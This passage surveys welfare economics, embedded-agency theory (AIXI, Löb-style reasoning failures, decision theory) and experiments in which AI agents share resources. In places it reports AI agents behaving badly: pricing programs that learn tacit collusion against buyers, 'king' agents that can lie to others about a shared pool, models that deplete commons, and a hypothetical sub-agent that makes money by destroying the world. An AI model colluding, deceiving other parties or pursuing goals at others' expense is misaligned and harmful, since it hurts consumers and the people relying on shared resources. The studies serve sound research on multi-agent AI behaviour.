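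Sugden concludes that people adopt different purposes in different settings and have no general need to combine them into a single self. He thinks the ideal of a unified self repeats the mistake of assuming an inner rational agent, because it treats ordinary psychological influences as alien to the self. Deci and Ryan describe a man who is committed to saving for retirement but buys a useless product after seeing an advertisement. They say he did not act autonomously, because he would reject the purchase on reflection. Sugden replies that the man saw the advertisement and chose consciously, even if he didn't know how it had affected him.

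He accepts that people need to feel competent and to govern their own affairs, and that regulators can properly protect these abilities in shops and markets. But he objects to making lifelong self-creation an aim of public policy. He suspects that most people care about it less than his critics suppose, though surveys would be needed to test this. His argument also does not address adaptive preferences. For example, a woman who has learned not to want an education may gain little when a college opens nearby.

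### Accepting that some choices have no right answer

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) agrees with much of Sugden's criticism but thinks economists can still rank some options. She begins with a dilemma about purified preferences. If they are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against her better judgment, which is implausible for people who face Allais's gambles. If they are only hypothetical, they may not express what the person cares about. Someone who had all public information might have no wish to read, but that does not show that reading is useless to her now.

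Thoma proposes judging welfare by a person's more basic desires, such as those for health, pleasant food and low cost. People form preferences between particular options by combining these desires when they have to choose. The desires are often too vague to determine a single ranking, so Joe may combine them one way when the cake is in front and another way when the fruit is, without being wrong either time.

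She defends a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed in 2007 and 2009, in which the economist first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. Bernheim later set two conditions for discarding a choice. The person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information available to them, and they would have chosen something else if they had understood the options correctly. If Joe wants to avoid sugar but takes a muffin because he misread its label, the economist can ignore that choice.

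Among the remaining choices, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Joe takes either cake or fruit over a stale sandwich, wherever the manager puts them. Cake and fruit are both better for him than the sandwich, but neither is better than the other. The manager should correct misleading labels and avoid steering him towards the sandwich, but she has no reason based on his welfare to put fruit ahead of cake.

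This weakens the authority of preference, because choices become evidence about Joe's desires, and his desires settle what is good for him. A practical drawback is that one unusual choice can undo a ranking. If Joe once takes the sandwich because he is late and it is the only food within reach, the economist can no longer rank it below the cake. Thoma sees another difficulty with her approach, which allows others to correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want. She asks why someone who defers to people about their ends should not also defer to them about the means.

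The three standards give different verdicts on changes the manager might make. Suppose the cake is in front, so Joe will take it if nothing changes:

| Change | Purified preferences | Thoma | Sugden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the fruit to the front | Better, if his purified preference is for fruit | No verdict | No verdict |
| Add a soup he would never choose | No difference | No difference | Better |
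| Stop selling cake | Better, if his purified preference is for fruit | No verdict | Worse |

Sunstein and Thaler would still oppose the last change, because they want to preserve freedom of choice.

### A person who is more than her preferences

In *Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics* (2024), the economist John Davis rejects the picture of the individual behind this debate. He argues that economists came to identify a person with her utility function, and that their reason for thinking this describes real people is a fallacy. If Joe maximizes utility, his choices will fit a utility function, but choices that fit one don't prove that he is maximizing utility. For example, a customer who always took the nearest food would also look consistent if the counter's layout never changed.

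Davis contrasts an internalist view, on which autonomy depends on a person's private subjectivity, with an externalist view, on which it depends on economic and social institutions. If a cleaner buys cake during a ten-minute break, an internalist might ask whether she endorses her taste for cake, while an externalist would ask whether her wages and shift allow her to eat anything else. Externalists are therefore close to Oshana, who held that autonomy depends on a person's actual power over her life.

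Davis favours replacing the isolated individual with one embedded in society and history. He examines four recent externalist proposals and finds that they all count the ability to adjust as part of what a person is. But they still treat people as made up only of preferences, so he thinks they cannot explain how people choose and act freely.

He rejects the authority of preference because he considers preference too narrow to represent the many ways people value things. His view gives the manager no rule for arranging the counter. Under it, she would consider her prices and opening hours, and whether customers have any say in what she sells. Much of what affects customers, such as the length of their breaks, is outside her control. Giving them a say would not always settle which food goes in front, because majority votes can form a cycle, as Arrow showed, and the result could then depend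 on the order of the votes.

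## Artificial agents that are part of the world they model (from 2005)

Davis wanted economists to replace the isolated individual with one embedded in society and history. Some computer scientists have asked for a similar change in the theory of artificial agents, because a program is literally embedded in its world. It runs on a physical machine, other programs can predict what it will do, and a second copy of it may be running elsewhere.

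Much of the theory of artificial agents belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward takes the place of utility. The environment is whatever turns the program's actions into observations and rewards, and in the standard theory it does not contain the program.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this picture to its limit with AIXI, a mathematical agent that he proposed in 2000 and developed in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*,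 give the formula for its action at step k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after "arg max", "max" and "Σ" show what each ranges over. On the right, q is a program that, when run on a computer U, would have output the observations (o) and rewards (r) in question in response to the agent's actions (a). Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square brackets hold the total reward up to the last step, m. The sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" builds in the assumption that the agent will choose well later.

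Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. Both programs give a reward of 1 for going left. For going right, the shorter gives 0 and the longer gives 3. With one step remaining, the expected reward is 1 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. With ten steps remaining, going left every time gives a total of 10. Going right once shows which program is correct, so AIXI can choose the better direction for the remaining nine steps. This gives an expected total of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, so AIXI goes right.

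AIXI thus plans its whole life in advance, which Savage thought absurd to require of people. It also separates agent from environment further than he did. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating her. AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing until step m, whatever happens to the machine it runs on. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

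### An agent inside its environment

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast this kind of agent with one that is separate from its environment. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can think about and alter herself. *Embedded Agents* (2018), an earlier version of the account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the best current theories of rational agency as sharing Alexei's separation from his environment.

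Emmy has trouble even comparing her options. If she were as logical as Savage's ideal person and knew her own program, she would know what she was about to do. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. For an act she is certain not to take, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

Reasoning by proof can be worse. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

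1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the program will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this.
4. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.

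The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking does not help, because the reasoning contains no mistake.

One remedy is to make the program try each action at random now and then, so that it learns from experience. But a random act can have different results from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her character perfectly. The interviewer would not hire her if she were a person who steals, but could not foresee a single theft on a random impulse, so that theft might benefit her.

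Prediction by others matters in honest dealings too. In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. He then states the probability p that it is high, and she loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 on each high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Never showing is therefore the better rule, although showing a low card would save her 25 cents at that moment.

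Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends following whichever rule would have seemed best beforehand. Its weakness is that the agent's earlier self would have to foresee every situation, but Emmy keeps encountering new ones.

#### Models, successors and parts

Demski and Garrabrant describe four groups of problems, including the choice between acts and the modeling of the world. Simon had said that people cannot list every outcome. More computing power would not be enough for Emmy, because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of herself. A model can also change what it describes. If a road crew looks at a map of the road's future route and deliberately builds a different one, no map it sees will be accurate.

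The third group concerns what they call robust delegation. Emmy can improve herself or build a more capable successor, and she needs to trust the result without being able to predict what it will do. The results so far apply only to limited kinds of decision procedure, such as satisficers. A successor can also pursue a measure of her goal too literally. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays worse than one would expect from its height.

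Finally, parts of an agent may work against the whole. If Emmy wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent to raise money, the sub-agent may propose plans that make money by destroying the world. She could also create such a sub-agent by accident while searching for a good solution.

### Agents that predict each other

If two programs each run the other to see what it will do, neither finishes. Game theorists avoid the loop by looking for a Nash equilibrium, but Demski and Garrabrant object that this takes as given that the agents know how the others behave, without explaining how they could learn it.

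Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a partial answer in 1993. They showed that play in a repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if the players learn by Bayes' rule and each starts with a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to how the others really behave.

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly choose heads or tails, and Ann wins when they match. Each considers only two possibilities, that the other always plays heads or always plays tails. Ann's best rule after the first round is to copy Bob's last move, but Bob gave that rule no probability. If he adds it to his list, he may decide to alternate between heads and tails, which Ann would then have to add to hers, and the additions may continue.

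AIXI has this problem in an extreme form. It considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's behavior. So if two AIXI agents share a world, neither includes that world among its hypotheses.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano got around this problem with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program cannot. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Agents that use one can give positive probability to worlds containing agents like themselves. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle increasingly well over time. But the agents still need unlimited computing power, so they do not show how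 Emmy could manage with a small brain.

### Predicting oneself together with the world

Hutter's agent, AIXI, predicts only what the environment will do. A direct way to embed it in the environment is to have it also predict its own actions, using a single set of hypotheses for both. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this pattern, but they proved that, for some sequences of actions, the version that predicts itself never becomes reliably confident of it.

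This failure may never occur in practice. No program could compute the sequences that cause it, and the agent might not choose one. If one also rescales the agent's probabilities to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment. The difficulty arises because the agent's own behavior lies outside the set of things it considers possible, so its beliefs lack a grain of truth.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Google, set out to supply it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They describe agents whose hypotheses are "universes", each of which covers the agent's own behavior together with everything else. After acting, such an agent discards or gives less weight to the universes in which it would have acted differently, and this can change what it expects from others.

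Suppose an agent is about to play one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a program much like itself, and considers four universes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

Before acting, the agent assigns a 50% probability to the other program cooperating. If the agent cooperates, only the top row remains possible, and the probability that the other cooperates rises to 45/50 = 90%. If the agent defects, that probability falls to 10%. The two programs exchange no signals, but the agent's act is evidence about the other's because the same design may explain both choices.

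Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection, which they call functional similarity, by comparing the probability of a universe with the product of the separate probabilities of its two parts. In the universe where both cooperate, the functional similarity is log₂(0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.85 bits. If all four universes had a probability of 25%, it would be zero in each of them.

#### What the paper proves

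According to one theorem, if the agent's hypotheses contain a grain of truth about the real universe, its predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, including predictions of its own actions and those of other learning agents. The total error along the way is at most log(1/w), where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the real universe. With the probabilities above, this limit is 1.15 bits for the universe where both cooperate, compared with 2 bits for an agent that treats its own behavior and the other's as unrelated. For a universe where the two choices differ, the limit is worse, at 4.3 bits instead of 2.

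Another result is that an agent whose beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment behaves exactly like an ordinary agent. So self-prediction changes behavior only if it also gives the agent information about the rest of the world.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that suitable sets of universes exist, using either reflective oracles or a construction of their own. When the agents favor simple universes, their beliefs about themselves and others are never independent. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. This gives the agent a reason to take similarity seriously before it has seen any evidence, although whether two real agents are similar remains a question of fact.

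In repeated games, these agents come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong. For example, a program that cooperates in every round never learns how its opponent would have responded to a defection.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

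The four universes gave a 90% chance that the other program would match the agent's choice. The general case uses the payoffs from earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, otherwise 5 and 0). If the copy matches with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes, then:

- Cooperating is worth 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p.
- Defecting is worth 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 3p is more than 5 − 4p, so p must be above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues use 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator, which makes the threshold 75%.

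This is a calculation in evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists, among them David Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, hold that an agent should count only what its act brings about. On this view, the agent should use the same probability of cooperation for both of its options, because it cannot change what the copy does. In the example that probability is 50%, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3. Defecting also ranks higher at any other probability, because it is dominant.

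They would say that the first calculation counts evidence as influence. People who often visit the doctor are ill more often than others, but cancelling an appointment does not make anyone healthier. An evidential theorist can answer that the patient already knows her symptoms, so she learns nothing new about her health by cancelling. But this answer creates a problem in the dilemma. If an agent already knows its own inclinations well, it may learn little more about the copy from its final choice, in which case p no longer applies to both options.

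Evidential theorists also point out that two of their agents earn 3 each, while two causal agents earn 1 each. Causal theorists reply that this shows only that having a cooperative copy is an advantage, and that anyone who has one would earn 5 by defecting.

That reply is weakest for an exact copy that receives the same inputs and uses no randomness. To earn 5, the agent would need one program to give two different answers to the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea of treating exact copies as fully under an agent's "logical control", which would drop sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they do not know how to define this. If a near-copy matches the agent 90% of the time because the same company trained it, different answers are quite possible, and the causal objection still applies. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule partly because it allows new forms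 of cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate this kind of conditional probability, but neither reason would persuade a causal theorist that the rule is right.

### When a group is one agent

Programs that predict one another may behave so much like a unit that it is simpler to describe them as one agent. Ross allowed economists to call anything an agent if they could attach a utility function to it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* when such a description is accurate. They define an agent by its behavior, so that a part of a system is an agent, relative to a utility function, if it responds rationally to that function however the rest of the system changes. In their main version, responding rationally means maximizing expected utility.

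This definition needs a safeguard, because if a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every act maximizes it. A stone lying still would count as maximizing, as would a parliament voting at random. No behavior could contradict such a description, so it rules nothing out. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior changes in at least two different settings. This excludes the stone but not something that changes for no purpose, so a modeller still needs a utility function that some behavior would contradict.

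For a group, they compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model of the whole. The simpler model is valid if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to how part of the system works. One way to predict an effect is to apply the change to the members, work out what they do, and then describe the result at the level of the group. The other is to translate the change into the group's terms first and use the simpler model. Both methods should give the same prediction.

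Jørgensen and colleagues use the example of a common type of learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither aims at the reward itself. But if an engineer moves the reward from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the hall, the critic revises its predictions and the actor goes to the hall. They prove that a single agent that maximizes reward is a valid model of the actor and critic together. They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a rule that stays the same whatever else changes, provided the simpler model keeps all the detail about what the group's decision depends on.

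#### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen gains from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with only five agents could predict the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that predicted no change.

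| Voting method | Average error of the five-agent model | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. In the simulation, a country behaves much like one agent if it uses this method or a vote that selects the median proposal, but not if a randomly chosen citizen decides. So whether a group counts as an agent can depend on its institutions as well as its members. The simulation assumes simple preferences and citizens who always reach a Nash equilibrium, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept.

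Treating each country as one agent does not make the countries cooperate. Suppose all five countries have the utility 12q − q² − Q², where q is a country's own pollution and Q is the total. In the Nash equilibrium, each sets q at 1 and has a utility of −14. If they could agree to pollute equally at the best common level, each would set q at about 0.23 and have a utility of about 1.4. The test measures only whether a model predicts what citizens do together, so it does not show that they reason as a team.

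### What these agents still maximize

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues include themselves in their hypotheses about the environment, but their rule for choosing actions is almost the same as an ordinary agent's. When the version that does full planning chooses, it ignores its predictions of its own actions and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. One can construct an ordinary agent that behaves identically by giving it a single environment in which the copy's behavior depends directly on its own. That agent would be wrong about why its choice matches the copy's. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, this one does not explain where preferences come from, because the rewards come from outside the agent.

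Individual choice changes more, because each agent still asks "what should I do?" but no longer treats the others' acts as unrelated to its own. This is enough to solve the Hi-Lo game, where matching on Hi pays each player 2 and matching on Lo pays each 1. If a partner matches a player's choice with probability p, Hi is worth 2p to her and Lo is worth p, so Hi is better whenever p is above zero. She can reach this conclusion without asking "what should we do?", as a team reasoner would. If the partner's choice is unrelated to hers, this reasoning no longer settles what she should choose.

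The same condition limits what embedded agents would do to protect a shared resource. In the earlier pasture example, each of ten herders gains 1 from adding a cow and loses 0.3 for every cow that anyone adds. If each of the other nine matches a herder's choice with probability p, that herder can expect 0.7 − 2.7p from adding a cow and −2.7(1 − p) from holding back. Holding back is better when p is above about 63%, so self-interested herders who think enough alike would protect the grass. A grazing program that shares the pasture with unrelated programs has no such reason to hold back, and neither does Clark's sole owner, who has no copies.

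## Experiments with artificial agents that share an environment (from 2017)

In theory, self-interested programs that make decisions in similar enough ways will protect a shared pasture. Researchers have tested how programs behave in practice by having them manage simulated fisheries, energy reserves and other shared resources.

If the agents deplete their shared resource, the cause may be the individual agent, which might take too much no matter which agents it is with. It may also be the relations between agents, such as distrust or one agent's power over the rest, or the rules, such as how fast the resource regrows or how many agents use it. An experimenter can separate these causes only by changing one and holding the others fixed.

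### Programs that learned by trial and error

Pérolat and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied programs that learn from rewards how to harvest a shared resource. In Gordon's model of the fishery, the economist assumes how boats behave. Each of these programs instead learns how to behave, and what it learns depends on what the others are doing at the time, because their actions affect its rewards.

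In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs set prices in a standard model of a market with few sellers. Each program used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each choice will earn and corrects the estimate after every round. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing any price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raising prices again.

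Suppose each of two sellers earns $10 a day at the high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $15 on the first day, but only $4 a day for the next three days while the other punishes it. Its total over the four days is $27 instead of $40.

Each program pursued only its own profit, without concern for the other sellers. The high prices came from strategies that respond to the others' earlier actions, and such strategies work only when the same sellers meet repeatedly. The result held when Calvano and colleagues changed the number of sellers, their costs and the demand for their goods. It also shows that cooperation among agents can harm other people, in this case the buyers.

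### The GovSim fishery

Later experimenters used large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models can discuss a problem with each other and need no training in the particular game. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim with three shared resources: a fishery, a pasture and an environment that agents can pollute. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, explain that each group has five agents, all running on the same model.

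Each month, the agents in the fishery decide at the same time how much to catch, then talk freely. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first. The survival rate is the share of runs that reach the twelfth month.

Slight overfishing can quickly ruin such a fishery. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, because the 50 tonnes they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes instead, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month they empty the lake.

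Piatti and colleagues found that all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. They tested models from 2024 or earlier. Communication was important to success, as in Ostrom's experiments with people.

The agents may have failed because they were greedy or because they had not worked out where their catches would lead. The researchers tested the second explanation by adding a sentence to the instructions that told the agents how much each could take without shrinking the stock (10 tonnes in the example above). *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) notes that this improved cooperation. At least some of the overfishing therefore seems to have come from poor foresight, although the added sentence also suggests a fair share and may have worked partly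 for that reason.

GovSim's comparison of groups with and without discussion shows that a rule about communication matters. But each standard group consisted of copies of one model with equal rights, so we cannot tell from its success or failure how that model would behave among different agents.

### From four agents to hundreds

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by having models write strategies in advance instead of asking them for every move. The researchers told a model to be either collective or selfish, using several synonyms for each attitude, and asked it to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, and the researchers ran these strategies in groups of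 up to 256.

Every game lasted 20 rounds. The agents could not communicate, and each saw only how many members of its group had cooperated in the previous round. In the common-pool game, an agent could take a modest share of a stock or twice as much. The stock recovered fully if everyone took the modest share, but it ran out permanently if everyone took double in the first round.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. Users tended to copy others whose assistants had earned more. The table shows where the population ended up. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

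| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, a contributor loses more when the group is larger. She gives up 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. In a group of 4 she gets back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64 she gets back about 0.03, a net loss of about 0.97.

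Small groups also make it easier for cooperation to spread. If half the users choose the collective attitude and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of four contains only collective agents. Such groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. A group of 64 would almost never contain only collective agents.

In these simulations, the models, the instructions and the basic form of each game stayed the same while the group size changed, so the fall in welfare comes from group size. Welfare still fell when the researchers varied how strongly users favored higher earnings, although the exact figures changed.

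The results also depended on the model. In the public goods game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while groups using only GPT's selfish strategies produced nearly the worst possible result. In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of 4 whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies reached only 50% of the possible welfare. A user's request for a "collective" assistant is therefore not enough to predict what a group of such assistants will do.

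Willis and colleagues varied attitude, group size and the mix of strategies separately, so they could distinguish the effects of disposition from those of the rules. They could say little about relations between agents, because anonymous agents with fixed strategies cannot come to trust or avoid a particular partner.

### A shared energy reserve

Experimenters can also vary scarcity in the environment without changing the agents. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had four copies of a model share a simulated energy reserve for 24 rounds. They did 180 runs, using GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

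Each of the four agents managed a site that had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night. Even if an agent stored all its surplus, it was 2.75 kWh short, so together they needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. An agent could also reduce its flexible demand, give some of its surplus to the reserve, or use the electricity grid as a backup.

The reserve held up to 60 kWh and renewed itself by the same formula as Clark's fish stock, fastest when half full. The researchers varied only the renewal rate. The reserve could replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round, so demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times that maximum.

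Each agent had instructions to maintain its own electricity service throughout the run. The instructions included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could leave less for the whole group later, but no request to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see each other's withdrawals.

The table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it renewed fastest. A score of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two rows come from a calculation in which each agent maximizes only its own service and gives each round 95% or 90% of the weight of the one before.

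| Agents | Demand 0.8 | Demand 1.0 | Demand 1.1 | Demand 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish calculation, 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish calculation, 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as renewal could keep up with demand, but overused it once renewal could not. At the highest level of scarcity, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to take electricity from the grid, more than 90% of it in the second half of the run, so the agents that overused the reserve also faced the consequences.

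They could have avoided this by saving a little energy. At the highest scarcity, demand exceeded peak renewal by 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a round. With the reserve in good condition, each agent could have covered its share of this shortfall by saving about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its nightly demand.

Self-interest alone does not explain the result, because the selfish agents in the 95% calculation would have preserved the reserve. With that weighting, a round ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as the present one. At 90% it counts about 35% as much, and selfish agents run the reserve down. The language models' reserves followed a path like that of the impatient agents, although nobody had told the models to discount the future. (The calculation assumes an endless future and agents that always use the same fraction of what they could take, so it gives only a rough comparison.)

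The experiment shows that scarcity triggered the overuse. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, misunderstanding of how the reserve renews, and failure to coordinate could all produce the same behavior. When they had the models reason for longer at the highest scarcity, Gemini's score improved from 0.455 to 0.102, while the other two models did not improve. Poor planning may therefore explain much of the overuse by Gemini but not by the others.

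### Bosses and kings

In the energy experiment, all four agents had the same rights. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when one agent has power over the others, following an experiment that James Cox, Ostrom and James Walker had run with people. He used 11 models, with four copies of one model in each group, and ran each game five times, with up to 12 rounds per run.

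The group shared a pool of $120. The money left in the pool doubled after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each agent earned one point for every $3 it took, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, the equal version, all four agents chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each. In the second, a "boss" chose after seeing what the others had taken, with the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also chose last but could take everything that remained. In the fourth, the king also announced the size of the pool to the others beforehand, and could lie. The table gives the survival rates of six of the models.

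| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 11 models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

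Taking everything was usually a bad choice even for the king. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes it all earns 25 points and empties the pool. A king who takes only $15 earns 20 points, 5 for the money he takes and 15 for the $60 left in the pool. The $60 then doubles to $120, so he can earn 20 again in every later round. Taking everything is the better choice only in the last round. In the runs where GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool going to the end, their kings roughly followed this strategy, taking little at first and a large share in the final round.

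The agents often failed even when they could do the arithmetic. A peasant who knows the right amount to take cannot save the pool if the king takes the rest. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but its groups collapsed almost at once under a king. o4-mini detected every false announcement in its test, and its groups still collapsed in every game with a lying king.

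Since the same model played every role, a greedier model as king cannot explain the collapse. The boss had the same limit as everyone else, so the difference between the equal game and the boss game comes from moving last and seeing the others' choices, or from the title. The difference between the boss and king games comes mainly from removing the limit. The outcome also depended on the model, since GPT-4o's groups always survived under an ordinary king and GPT-5's never did.

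Borah's design cannot separate relations from rules, because here the rules create the relation. An economist could say that the king simply has more options than the others. A relational critic could reply that he has these options only because the others must choose first and cannot stop him. Both descriptions fit the results. The titles themselves may also have had an effect, since language models learn from texts in which kings often behave badly. Borah lists the Western vocabulary of bosses and kings among the study's limitations.

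### Telling agents to trust each other

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, changed the relations between agents in GovSim without changing the rules. They added sentences to the agents' instructions that described the relations between each pair. Attitude was how favorably one agent regarded another, trust was how far it believed the other's statements, and influence was how it responded to the other's proposals. Each relation could be positive or negative, and every agent knew all of them.

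They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct in groups of three or five copies, with five runs for each arrangement. In the groups of three, those with only positive relations managed the fishery clearly better than those with only negative ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and relation type. The other two results, both for Qwen, were uncertain.

Adding friendly relations did not always help, however. Compared with groups whose instructions did not mention relations, LLaMA's groups of five often did much better with positive relations, GPT-4.1's did about the same, and the other two models' groups sometimes did better and sometimes worse. The results also depended on which pairs of agents the instructions described. For LLaMA with positive influence, the study's sustainability score rose by 41 points when the relations linked the five agents in a chain,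 but by only 0.3 points when they formed a branching tree.

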